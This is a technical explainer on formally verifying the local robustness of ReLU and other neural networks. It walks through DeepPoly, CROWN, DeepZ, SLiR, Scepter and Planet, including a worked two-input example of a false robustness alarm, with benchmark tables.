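# Linear encodings of neural networks and the refinement of false robustness alarms

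## The robustness question and why approximate proofs raise false alarms

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. Testing can check only a sample of that set, which is usually infinite for images or sensor readings. The worry behind the field is that someone can take a picture that a network labels correctly, change it too slightly for a person to notice, and get a different label. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave this behaviour as a reason to want formal guarantees before networks steer cars or advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

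A proof needs a precise statement. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) points out that it is extremely hard to specify when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a network to recognize one. Stability is easier to specify. It requires that if the network classifies a given picture as a dog, it also classifies every nearly identical picture as a dog.

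### Balls, margins and rivals

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's output vector v, computes Av + b with a fixed weight matrix A and bias vector b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The activation function here is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer often omits the activation function. A classifier outputs one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score.

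"Nearly identical" inputs are usually defined as those in an L-infinity ball, which contains every input x′ whose coordinates each differ from the given input x by at most a radius r. Images in the MNIST data set of handwritten digits have 28 × 28 grey pixels, so a ball of radius 0.03 lets all 784 pixels shift at once, each independently by up to 0.03. This ball is a cube, and two linear inequalities per pixel describe it completely. Wurm (2024) notes in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that, unlike Euclidean distance, L-infinity and the sum of absolute differences lead to linear constraints, and that they are the only L-p distances that do.

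Local robustness means that the network gives the same class to every input in the ball. "Local" refers to the single input at the centre. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, which compares all pairs of nearby inputs, but checking it requires two copies of the network side by side, and they could prove it only for small networks.

For a computer the handiest form of the property is numerical. Let c be the correct class, the one that the network gives to x itself, and let t be any rival. The margin against t at x′ is

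f_c(x′) − f_t(x′),

the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. The network is locally robust exactly when this margin stays positive for every rival over the whole ball. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, accordingly treat robustness as a minimisation problem: find the smallest margin and look at its sign. Since a margin is a linear expression in the outputs, one can even fold it into the weights of the last layer, as in *Fast and Complete* (2020), and ask only whether one number can drop to zero or below.

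With ten digits, the correct digit must score higher than each of the other nine, so robustness is nine inequalities joined by "and". Its negation is nine inequalities joined by "or", because the property fails if any other digit's score equals or exceeds the correct digit's. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the tool DeepSRGR, writes this negation as the disjunction of y_c − y_t ≤ 0 over all t other than c, where c is the correct digit and y_c is its score.

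Because the cases are joined by "or", a verifier cannot pass them all to a linear solver at once. Each case is one linear inequality, which defines a half-space of outputs, but the union of nine half-spaces is in general not convex, and linear solvers accept only constraints that must all hold together. The verifier therefore checks each of the nine rivals separately, looking for a point in the ball where t scores at least as high as c. Ruling out such a point for every rival proves robustness, while finding an actual input where even one rival does so refutes it.

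### Why exact answers are expensive

If the network had no ReLUs, each of the nine questions would be a linear program (LP), which minimises or maximises a linear expression under linear inequalities. LPs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and Wurm shows that checking robustness for such networks also takes polynomial time.

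A ReLU prevents this because y = max(0, z) has two cases: either z ≥ 0 and y = z (the neuron is active), or z ≤ 0 and y = 0 (it is inactive). If the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function and the problem is an LP. But the states aren't known in advance and vary over the ball, and n neurons allow up to 2^n combinations. For 300 neurons, that is up to about 10^90 LPs.

A smarter method almost certainly could not avoid the enumeration in general. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for one would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method.

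Their hardness argument builds a network out of a logic puzzle. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is true and 0 if none is. One such ReLU per clause, plus a final neuron that adds up the clauses, gives a network whose output reaches the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier would therefore be a fast puzzle solver.

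The original proof had holes, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs an extra component that forces each input to be 0 or 1, or close to it. The component in the 2017 version let through every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

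which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else. (Katz and colleagues fixed the same gap in a later extended version, slightly differently.) The other hole concerned the certificate. The violating input itself looks like the obvious candidate, but the argument gave no bound on how many digits it might take to write down. Sälzer and Lange used the list of active and inactive neurons instead. Given that list, only an LP remains to solve.

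This second repair is more useful for building a verifier because it shows that the hard part is the search over neuron states. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Suppose we have a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the value that enters a neuron while the input ranges over the ball. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and outputs its input unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. Only when l < 0 < u does the verifier have to guess the neuron's state, and such a neuron is called uncertain. With k uncertain neurons there are at most 2^k cases, however many neurons the network has in total, and better bounds can make k smaller.

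Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a violation exists. Whether the network is robust is the complementary question, and Bollig places questions of that universal form among the coNP-complete problems, the complements of NP-complete ones. Papers tend to call both questions NP-complete. The distinction matters little for running time, since neither has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. However, a violation has a short certificate, consisting of the neuron states and, in Wurm's version, the index of the output condition that fails. No comparably short certificate is known for robustness in general.

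Simplifying the network does not make the hardness go away:

- Sälzer and Lange proved it for networks with just one layer and one output.
- Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved it for two layers and one output over any input set that contains an open set, as every L-infinity ball does, so an oddly shaped set of inputs is not to blame.
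- *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) has a proof for networks only four neurons wide, provided that they may be deep.

All of this concerns the worst case. In practice exact verifiers are often much faster, though their running time can grow steeply with the radius. Reluplex, the tool of Katz and colleagues, extends a standard LP algorithm so that it splits a neuron into its two states only when it has to. They ran it on a prototype collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, designed for unmanned aircraft. At one of their five test inputs, Reluplex proved robustness for radius 0.01 in 6 seconds. At the same input it needed 1,331 seconds for radius 0.05 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, for radius 0.1. This is probably mostly because a wider ball gives neurons more room to change state.

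Another exact route is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which means an LP in which some variables must be integers. For an uncertain neuron with input z, output y and bounds l and u, add a variable a that may only be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0, so these four linear inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly. The problem is now hard because the solver has to branch on the integer variables, one per uncertain neuron. Salman and colleagues report that MILP can handle medium-sized networks, but that it is quick for networks trained with verification in mind and much slower for ordinary ones.

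### What over-approximation gains and loses

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every property. Katz and colleagues use "sound" more strictly, also requiring that reported violations be real. Reluplex and the MILP approach are both sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic. Their implementations use floating-point arithmetic, for which Katz and colleagues list better guarantees as future work.

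Fast verifiers keep soundness but give up completeness. They compute an over-approximation, a set that is simpler than the exact output set and contains every output the network can produce from the ball, and possibly others. Many do this by abstract interpretation, which passes simple sets of values, rather than single values, through the network layer by layer. DeepPoly, for example, keeps linear bounds on each activation. Others give an LP solver the triangle relaxation, the three inequalities that result when the variable a above can take any value between 0 and 1.

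The approximation is sound because the larger set contains every point that the network really produces. The smallest margin over the larger set is therefore a lower bound on the true smallest margin, and a positive lower bound proves robustness. The approximation also makes verification faster, because the verifier solves one convex problem, or sometimes makes a single pass of substitutions, instead of enumerating neuron states.

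The loss of precision matters when the lower bound is zero or negative, because we can't tell from the bound alone whether the network is vulnerable. The true minimum might also be negative, in which case the network is vulnerable, or it might be well above zero and the bound is lower only because of points the verifier added.

To check one rival, the verifier adds the inequality y_c − y_t ≤ 0 to the over-approximation. If no point satisfies all the constraints, the verifier has ruled out that rival. If some points do, they form a region that looks like a violation, which Yang and colleagues call a potential spurious region. The region contains a true counterexample if some input x* in the ball and output y* in the region satisfy y* = f(x*), meaning that the real network produces the violation. If the region is non-empty but the network produces none of its points, the region is spurious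 and the alarm is false.

A spurious counterexample is a single violating point that the approximation allows but the network does not produce. It takes little compute to expose one by running the network on the point's input and comparing the outputs. But this rules out only one of infinitely many points, and a nearby point might be a real violation. The over-approximation contains everything the network can do, so any real violation by that rival must lie inside the region. The whole region is therefore spurious exactly when the property holds against that rival, so proving the alarm false means proving the property the verifier just failed to prove.

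The remedy is refinement, which means tightening the over-approximation and repeating the check. Katz and colleagues describe a 2010 method by Pulina and Tacchella that approximated smooth activation functions with piecewise linear ones and improved the approximation whenever it produced a spurious counterexample. The method handled networks of at most 20 hidden neurons. Later systems differ in which part of the approximation they tighten and what information they use to do it.

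### A network small enough to check by hand

Yang and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two inputs and two outputs, small enough to follow every step on paper. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1], which is the L-infinity ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). The network computes

x3 = x1 − x2
y1 = ReLU(x3)
y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2.5)

At the centre, y1 = 0 and y2 = 2.5, so the network chooses class 2. Class 1 is the only other class, so local robustness means that y2 − y1 > 0 over the whole square.

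The input to the second ReLU is lowest at x1 = x2 = −1, where it is 0.5. It is never negative, so the neuron is always active and y2 = x1 + x2 + 2.5. The first ReLU receives x3, which ranges from −2 to 2. It is the network's only uncertain neuron, so there are two cases, one where it is active and one where it is inactive.

If x1 ≥ x2, then y1 = x1 − x2 and

y2 − y1 = (x1 + x2 + 2.5) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2 + 2.5.

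Since x2 is at least −1, this is at least 0.5.

If x1 < x2, then y1 = 0 and the margin is x1 + x2 + 2.5. Both inputs are at least −1, so the margin is again at least 0.5.

The difference y2 − y1 equals 0.5 at, for instance, x1 = 1, x2 = −1, where y1 = 2 and y2 = 2.5, so its true minimum is 0.5. The network is therefore robust on the whole square, and any verifier that reports a possible violation here has raised a false alarm.

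The minimum margin occurs along the entire edge x2 = −1. Moving along that edge from x1 = −1 to x1 = 1 raises y1 from 0 to 2 and y2 from 0.5 to 2.5 at the same rate, so the margin stays at 0.5. An approximation that relaxes the relationship between y1 and the inputs may not preserve this margin. Suppose it allows y1 = 0.8 at the corner x1 = x2 = −1, where the network gives 0. With y2 = 0.5, the margin is then −0.3, which is a spurious counterexample. Running the network on (−1, −1) shows that it is spurious, but the approximation will also allow violating points at inputs near that corner, and no finite number of runs can rule them all out.

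## DeepPoly: computing linear bounds layer by layer

The simplest form of abstract interpretation gives every neuron an interval. On the example network, the two scores get y1 ∈ [0, 2] and y2 ∈ [0.5, 4.5], which give a lower bound of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 on the margin y2 − y1. The true minimum is 0.5. Both intervals are exact, and the bound is loose only because it treats the two scores as independent. They depend on the same inputs, and y1 is highest at one corner of the square while y2 is lowest at another.

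A verifier could instead keep every linear relation between neurons, as general convex polyhedra do, but the number of inequalities can then grow exponentially. Singh, Gehr and colleagues proposed a compromise called DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). DeepPoly uses two variables for each neuron, one for its weighted input sum and one for its output, and orders all variables from input to output. For each variable it stores one lower and one upper linear bound, both written in terms of earlier variables, and two numbers, l and u, that bound the variable's value. A network with n variables therefore has 2n linear bounds.

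Most of these bounds are exact. A weighted sum is already linear, so it serves as both its own lower and upper bound. A ReLU whose state is fixed is also linear, so DeepPoly only has to approximate the ReLUs whose state is uncertain.

### Two lines around an uncertain ReLU

Take an uncertain neuron with input z between l and u and output y. The graph of ReLU bends upwards, so the straight line between its two end points lies on or above it everywhere in between. Those end points are (l, 0) and (u, u). The line through them has slope u/(u − l), which gives the upper bound

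y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The error is largest at the kink z = 0, where ReLU outputs 0 and the line has height −l·u/(u − l).

The output y satisfies y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, and therefore y ≥ λz for any λ from 0 to 1. The triangle relaxation keeps both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. DeepPoly keeps a single lower bound, y ≥ λz, because with two per neuron, a later sum containing p such neurons with positive weights would have 2^p possible combinations of lower bounds.

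To pick λ, DeepPoly minimises the area between the two lines over [l, u], which is

½(u − l)(u − λ(u + l)).

This expression is linear in λ, so its minimum is reached at λ = 0 or λ = 1. The area is ½u(u − l) at λ = 0 and −½l(u − l) at λ = 1. DeepPoly therefore takes λ = 0 if u ≤ −l and λ = 1 otherwise. This gives the lower bound y ≥ 0 for a neuron whose range is mostly negative and y ≥ z for one whose range is mostly positive.

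With λ = 1, DeepPoly records l as the numerical lower bound on y, even though l is negative and a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Singh and colleagues accept this because their computations rely on the numerical interval containing every value that the linear bounds allow.

### Back-substitution

DeepPoly computes numeric bounds from these lines by back-substitution. To find a lower bound on a quantity, it starts with the quantity's linear expression and replaces the variables with their linear bounds, working back from the latest layer until only the network's inputs remain.

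The sign of each coefficient determines which bound to insert. The expression 3a − 2b is smallest when a is small and b is large, so a lower bound on it needs the lower bound on a and the upper bound on b. In general, the expression v + Σ w_j·x_j turns into

v + Σ w_j·(lower bound on x_j) + Σ w_j·(upper bound on x_j),

where the first sum runs over the positive coefficients and the second over the negative ones. For an upper bound on the quantity the two choices swap. After each replacement the verifier collects terms. At the end, every input with a positive coefficient takes the lowest value in its range and every input with a negative coefficient takes the highest.

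The gain over intervals comes from collecting terms, because contributions from different neurons can cancel. Singh and colleagues show this on a network with p = ReLU(x1 + x2) and q = ReLU(x1 − x2), where both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. Each of p and q can reach 2, so intervals bound p + q by 4. The upper lines are 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 and 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1. In their sum x2 cancels, which leaves x1 + 2 and a bound of 3. (The true maximum is 2.)

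For the same reason, DeepPoly treats the margin as one more neuron and back-substitutes it as a single expression. In the same network, the two output scores lie in [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], so subtracting the intervals would show only that the margin is at least −1. But both scores contain the same hidden neuron, which cancels in the difference. Back-substitution therefore shows that the margin is at least 1, and the proof succeeds.

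The verifier needs l and u to construct a neuron's lines, so it runs back-substitution for the neurons of every layer as well as for the final margin. One run takes at most on the order of n²L operations, where n is now the width of the widest layer and L is the number of layers. The verifier can also stop a run at an intermediate layer and insert numerical bounds there, which saves time but loosens the result.

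DeepPoly stores each coefficient as a tiny interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up, so that the proof also holds in floating-point arithmetic. If the interval contains zero, the coefficient's sign is unknown, and DeepPoly uses the variable's numerical bounds instead.

### The first failed proof

On the example network, x3 = x1 − x2 lies in [−2, 2]. With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper line is 2(x3 + 2)/4, or 0.5·x3 + 1. The areas for λ = 0 and λ = 1 are equal, in which case DeepPoly takes λ = 0. The stored bounds are therefore

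0 ≤ y1 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1,
y2 = x1 + x2 + 2.5.

In the margin y2 − y1, the score y1 has a negative coefficient, so DeepPoly inserts its upper line:

y2 − y1 ≥ (x1 + x2 + 2.5) − (0.5·x3 + 1)
= (x1 + x2 + 2.5) − (0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1)
= 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5.

Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum is at x1 = x2 = −1, where the expression equals −0.5. Yang and colleagues report the same value. This bound is tighter than the −1.5 from intervals, but it is still negative, so the proof fails even though the network is robust.

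At that corner, x3 = 0, which is at the kink, and the upper line allows y1 = 1. The false alarm covers only one twenty-fourth of the square's area, a triangle in the corner where x1 + 3·x2 + 3 ≤ 0 and the bound is therefore zero or negative.

A different λ wouldn't have helped, since the calculation never used the lower line. A different upper line wouldn't have helped either. Any line that stays above ReLU on [−2, 2] is at least 0 at the left end and at least 2 at the right, so it is at least 1 in the middle. With a single upper line, the verifier therefore cannot get a bound above −0.5 unless it has a narrower range for x3.

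### CROWN, and curves in place of kinks

Shortly before DeepPoly appeared, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) published nearly the same computation, called CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. They describe it as a recursion on matrices. Each step multiplies a row of coefficients by a layer's weights, then multiplies each entry by the slope of the upper or lower line, depending on the entry's sign. For an L-infinity ball of radius r, the lower bound is the value of the final linear expression at the centre of the ball minus r times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. On the example network that is 1.5 − 1·(0.5 + 1.5) = −0.5, the same bound as before.

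This agreement holds for ReLU networks in general. Salman and colleagues put CROWN and DeepPoly in one family of verifiers, which use one upper and one lower line per neuron, whose slopes may differ. If both methods use the same lines, they make the same substitutions and reach the same bound. Any looseness in that bound comes mainly from the lines rather than from back-substitution. According to Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, back-substitution gives the same bound under mild conditions as an LP solver that receives the same two lines per neuron, and it is much faster.

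CROWN and DeepPoly bound smooth activation functions with different lines. Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and tanh are S-shaped curves that bend upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If a neuron's range is entirely positive, the chord between the end points lies below the curve and a tangent at any point lies above it. If the range is entirely negative, the chord lies above the curve and the tangents lie below it.

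A range that contains zero is harder because the curve bends both ways. DeepPoly compares the curve's slopes at l and at u and takes the smaller one. An S-shaped curve is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides, so nowhere in the range is it flatter than that. A line with this slope through the left end point therefore stays below the curve, and one through the right end point stays above it. CROWN instead draws its upper line from the left end point to the place where it just touches the curve, at the d ≥ 0 that solves

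(g(d) − g(l))/(d − l) = g′(d),

where g is the activation function and g′ its derivative. If the touching point lies beyond u, the chord is already a valid upper line.

For tanh on [−1, 1], DeepPoly's upper line has height 0.34 at z = 0, where tanh is 0, and CROWN's has height about 0.05. At z = 1, DeepPoly's line is exact, at 0.76, and CROWN's is too high, at 0.87. CROWN's line is tighter up to about z = 0.72. The two methods are interchangeable for ReLU, but on sigmoid and tanh networks either could give the better bound, depending on where in its range a neuron's input lies when the margin is smallest.

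### How much parallel lines lose

Some older verifiers require the two lines to be parallel. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented one of them, DeepZ, which represents the possible neuron values as a zonotope. Every neuron is a constant plus a weighted sum of shared symbols that each range over [−1, 1]. An uncertain ReLU adds a new symbol for its error, which forces the lower line to have the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). The enclosure is a parallelogram of area −l·u. DeepPoly's enclosure is never larger, and the two areas are equal only when u = −l. For l = −1 and u = 3, the area is 3 for the parallelogram, 2 for DeepPoly's enclosure and 1.5 for the triangle relaxation.

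Fast-Lin, CROWN's predecessor, also uses parallel lines. Zhang and colleagues found that letting the slopes differ raised the radius they could certify by up to 26%. To evaluate DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues took the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They dropped the images that the network misclassified and recorded the share of the remaining images for which each tool proved robustness.

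| Network | Hidden units | Radius | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

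DeepPoly has a large advantage on the fully connected networks, including the sigmoid and tanh ones, and was also faster on them. Its advantage is small on the convolutional networks, where it took much longer: 61 seconds per image at radius 0.2, compared with 7 for DeepZ. DeepZ makes better use of the many zero weights in a convolution. The convolutional networks were also trained with a method that uses zonotope bounds, which may be why DeepZ does so well on them. These percentages don't directly measure false alarms, because the images without a proof include some on which the network really is vulnerable.

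Singh and colleagues also tried splitting the set of inputs when a proof failed. They took an image of a 3, let each pixel's value change by up to 0.001, then let the image rotate by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. A single box around all the resulting images contained so many irrelevant ones that DeepPoly failed. The proof succeeded once they divided the range into 220 steps of half a degree and computed the box for each step from 300 smaller pieces. The proof took about eight minutes.

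### Choosing slopes for the final bound

The area rule treats each neuron separately, and minimizing the area does not always give a good bound on the margin. Suppose y = ReLU(z) with z in [−2, 2], and a later layer computes y − 0.5·z, where z reaches that layer through another neuron that is always active. The true minimum is 0. With λ = 0 the lower bound is −0.5·z, and with λ = 1 it is 0.5·z, both of which can be as low as −1. With λ = 0.5 the two terms cancel and the bound is 0. All three slopes give the same area, so the area rule gives no reason to prefer λ = 0.5. The rule can also switch a neuron from one slope to the other when its range narrows, so tighter ranges sometimes produce a worse final bound, which matters for DeepSRGR.

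Later methods start from a heuristic choice of slopes and improve them all together by gradient steps. Back-substitution turns any choice of slopes into a bound on the margin, and the verifier can compute how that bound changes with each slope. Every λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the bound is sound after every step and the verifier can stop at any time. Kern and colleagues describe α-CROWN as the leading method of this kind. It is the basis of α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

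With ReLU it is obvious which slopes are allowed. Newer activation functions such as GELU, which appears in GPT and BERT, have more complicated shapes, and someone has to work out valid lines for each of them by hand. The method of Kern and colleagues, SLiR, removes most of that work. It fixes a slope m and shifts the line mz upwards until it clears the function f, which means adding

b(m) = max over z in [l, u] of (f(z) − m·z).

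Using the minimum instead of the maximum gives the lower line. For sigmoid and tanh, the maximum lies either at an end of the range or where f has slope m, and a formula gives those points. For GELU and similar functions, SLiR first constructs two piecewise linear functions that are guaranteed to enclose f, then optimises over those. It needs to construct them only once, before the gradient steps begin. SLiR also restricts m to slopes that occur on the convex hull of the graph, because a line with any other slope is looser than some other line throughout the range.

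The measurements cover 100 MNIST images per network at radius 8/255. An attack algorithm searched for real violations, and the number of images on which it found none is an upper bound on how many any verifier could prove robust. The column for earlier methods gives the best result from three methods that choose good lines but do not optimise them further.

| Activation | No violation found | Best earlier method without optimisation | α-CROWN | SLiR |
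|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 73 | 70 | 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 76 | 47 | 76 |
| Mish | 92 | 28 | 6 | 66 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 11 | 9 | 86 |
| AtanSq | 88 | 16 | 3 | 25 |
| LogLog | 85 | 24 | failed | 32 |

The most striking row is for LiSHT, the function z·tanh(z). SLiR proved 86 images there, 81 of them with its starting slopes, so slope optimisation explains little of its gain over α-CROWN. Most of the gain probably comes from enclosing the function in one piece, because α-CROWN has no dedicated lines for functions like this and breaks them into elementary operations, each with its own error. On sigmoid and tanh, where α-CROWN does have hand-made lines, the two tools proved almost the same number of images (33 each on sigmoid, 21 against 20 on tanh), and SLiR took longer.

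The CIFAR-10 results are weaker. At radius 1/255, the attack found no violation on 60 candidate images for GELU. SLiR proved 21 of them, and the best method without optimisation proved 20. For LiSHT, no tool proved any of the 56 candidates. The attack may have missed violations on some of the unproved images, but it would be surprising if that accounted for most of them. Better lines alone evidently leave many false alarms.

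### Making the same bounds cheaper

Other work keeps the same lines but speeds up the arithmetic. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* describes GPUPoly, a version for graphics processors that is as precise as DeepPoly and faster on most networks. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) present a tool called Scepter in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*. Back-substitution is a chain of matrix products, and most entries of these matrices are zero, since a ReLU affects only its own neuron and each output of a convolution depends only on a small window of the input. Existing programs work out which blocks to multiply during every run. Scepter works this out once for a given network architecture and generates a program that it can reuse when the weights or the input ball change.

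Scepter ran DeepPoly on graphics processors 6.57 times as fast as GPUPoly and 5.69 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, the library that Kern and colleagues built SLiR into. These speedups are averages over the networks that both tools in each comparison could finish. Scepter also completed DeepPoly on the image classifiers ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The largest network that any competing DeepPoly implementation completed had about 968,000 neurons.

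A completed analysis produces bounds, but they may still be too loose to prove anything. In exact arithmetic, Scepter computes the same bounds as the general program it replaces, so any single run raises the same false alarms. Its speed helps when a verifier splits the input ball and analyses each piece separately. With a limit of 25 seconds per problem, the same splitting procedure proved 68 properties using Scepter that it ran out of time to prove using auto_LiRPA.

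## Planet and later LP verifiers: the whole network as one linear program

DeepPoly drops one of the two lower bounds on every uncertain ReLU and then substitutes neuron by neuron. A verifier can instead keep both bounds, combine the inequalities for all neurons into one linear program, and minimise with an LP solver. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) did this two years before DeepPoly, in a tool called Planet. Planet also searches over neuron states when the LP alone is inconclusive, which makes it complete.

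### The triangle and the two numbers it needs

For an uncertain neuron with input z, output y and bounds l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation consists of

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The points that satisfy all three constraints form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). No smaller convex set contains the graph of ReLU over [l, u].

The third inequality is DeepPoly's upper line, and it also follows from the MILP encoding. There, y ≤ u·a requires a ≥ y/u, and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a) requires a ≤ (z − l − y)/(−l). If a may be fractional, a suitable value exists exactly when

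y/u ≤ (z − l − y)/(−l),

which rearranges to the upper line.

The triangle's area is −l·u/2, so halving both bounds cuts it to a quarter. The verifier needs l and u before it can build the LP, and any sound method can supply them. Ehlers took them from interval arithmetic. Later LP verifiers often start with tighter bounds from back-substitution.

Planet uses its first LP to tighten the neuron bounds from which that LP was built. It minimises and maximises each neuron's value in turn, builds new triangles from the new bounds, and repeats until the bounds' combined change falls below 1.0. For very large networks, it stops after 5,000 updates, provided every neuron has had at least three. During this process, the constraints include the violation that Planet is searching for, an idea also central to DeepSRGR.

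Planet also handles max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of their inputs c_1, …, c_k and are common in image networks. With lower bounds l_i on the inputs, it requires the output d to satisfy

d ≥ c_i for every i, and d ≤ Σ c_i − Σ l_i + max l_i.

Ehlers calls these the tightest linear constraints possible, but they are the tightest only if the verifier ignores the inputs' upper bounds. For two inputs c_1 and c_2 in [0, 1], they allow an output of d = 2 at c_1 = c_2 = 1, where the real output is 1. Salman and colleagues also note that this relaxation is not optimal.

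### The example network as an LP

In the example network, x3 lies in [−2, 2] and the second ReLU is always active. The full LP is

minimise y2 − y1
subject to
−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1
−1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
x3 = x1 − x2
y1 ≥ 0
y1 ≥ x3
y1 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1
y2 = x1 + x2 + 2.5.

The objective falls as y1 rises, so the solver raises y1 to its upper line. The objective then becomes DeepPoly's expression, 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5, whose minimum is −0.5, at x1 = x2 = −1. The LP solution there has x3 = 0, y1 = 1 and y2 = 0.5. For the same input, the real network gives y1 = 0 and a margin of 0.5, so the LP raises the same false alarm as DeepPoly. The LP's one additional inequality, y1 ≥ x3, has no effect because it is already satisfied with slack at the solution (1 ≥ 0).

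One can check the value −0.5 without a solver. Adding the upper line on y1 with weight 1, x1 ≥ −1 with weight 0.5, x2 ≥ −1 with weight 1.5, and the two equations gives y2 − y1 ≥ −0.5. Any non-negative weights on the inequalities that leave only y2 − y1 and a constant in the sum prove a lower bound, and finding the weights that prove the largest one is called the dual problem. Back-substitution computes one valid set of weights directly, so it is fast but can't beat the LP optimum for the same l and u.

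DeepPoly's bound can be looser than the LP's. For y − 0.5·z, with y = ReLU(z) and z in [−2, 2], DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −1, while the true minimum is 0. The LP finds 0 by adding half of y ≥ 0 to half of y ≥ z, which gives y ≥ 0.5·z. Mixing the two lower bounds always produces a line y ≥ λz, so gradient steps on the slopes search essentially the same proofs as the LP solver. This helps explain why, as Kern and colleagues report, modern verifiers no longer rely on standard LP solvers and keep exactly two linear constraints per activation.

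### Planet's search over neuron states

When the LP cannot exclude a violation, Planet starts fixing neurons as inactive or active. It adds y = 0 and z ≤ 0 to make a neuron inactive, or y = z to make it active. Either addition shrinks the triangle to a line segment on which the LP matches ReLU exactly.

The example network needs only one such split. The margin is at least 0.5 whether the first ReLU is active or inactive, so neither of the two LPs has a solution with y2 − y1 ≤ 0, which completes the proof.

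For larger networks, Planet uses a SAT solver to direct the search. SAT solvers look for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. Planet gives the solver a variable for each possible state of each neuron. Before the solver guesses another state, Planet checks whether the LP still has a solution with the states fixed so far.

If the LP has no solution, no completion of this partial choice can produce a violation, and Planet adds a clause that forbids the partial choice. A short clause rules out more cases than a long one, so Planet searches for a small group of states that conflict. It gives every state constraint a slack variable, which measures how much the solution may break that constraint, and minimises the weighted sum of the slacks. It then repeatedly sets the largest slack to zero and solves again until no solution remains.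 The constraints whose slacks it set to zero form the conflict.

When the LP is feasible, Planet minimises the sum of the outputs of the neurons whose states are not yet fixed. This pushes the outputs towards the lower edges of their triangles, where the relaxation and ReLU agree. If the smallest possible sum is positive, at least one of these neurons must be active, and Planet adds this to the solver as a clause. Planet also propagates simple bounds through the network after each decision, since this often fixes further states with a small fraction of the computation an LP needs.

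If the LP still has a solution after the solver has fixed every state, that solution is a real violation. Planet is therefore sound and complete in exact arithmetic. The implementation uses double-precision numbers and compensates for rounding only with a fixed safety margin of 0.0001 in its comparisons.

Ehlers tested Planet on 500 problems about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. He compared it with Yices, a general solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, and Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs. Both were too slow to be practical on the plain encoding. Once he added Planet's linear inequalities to their input, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet on most problems, and Yices improved but stayed slower. The inequalities seem to have mattered at least as much as Planet's specialised search.

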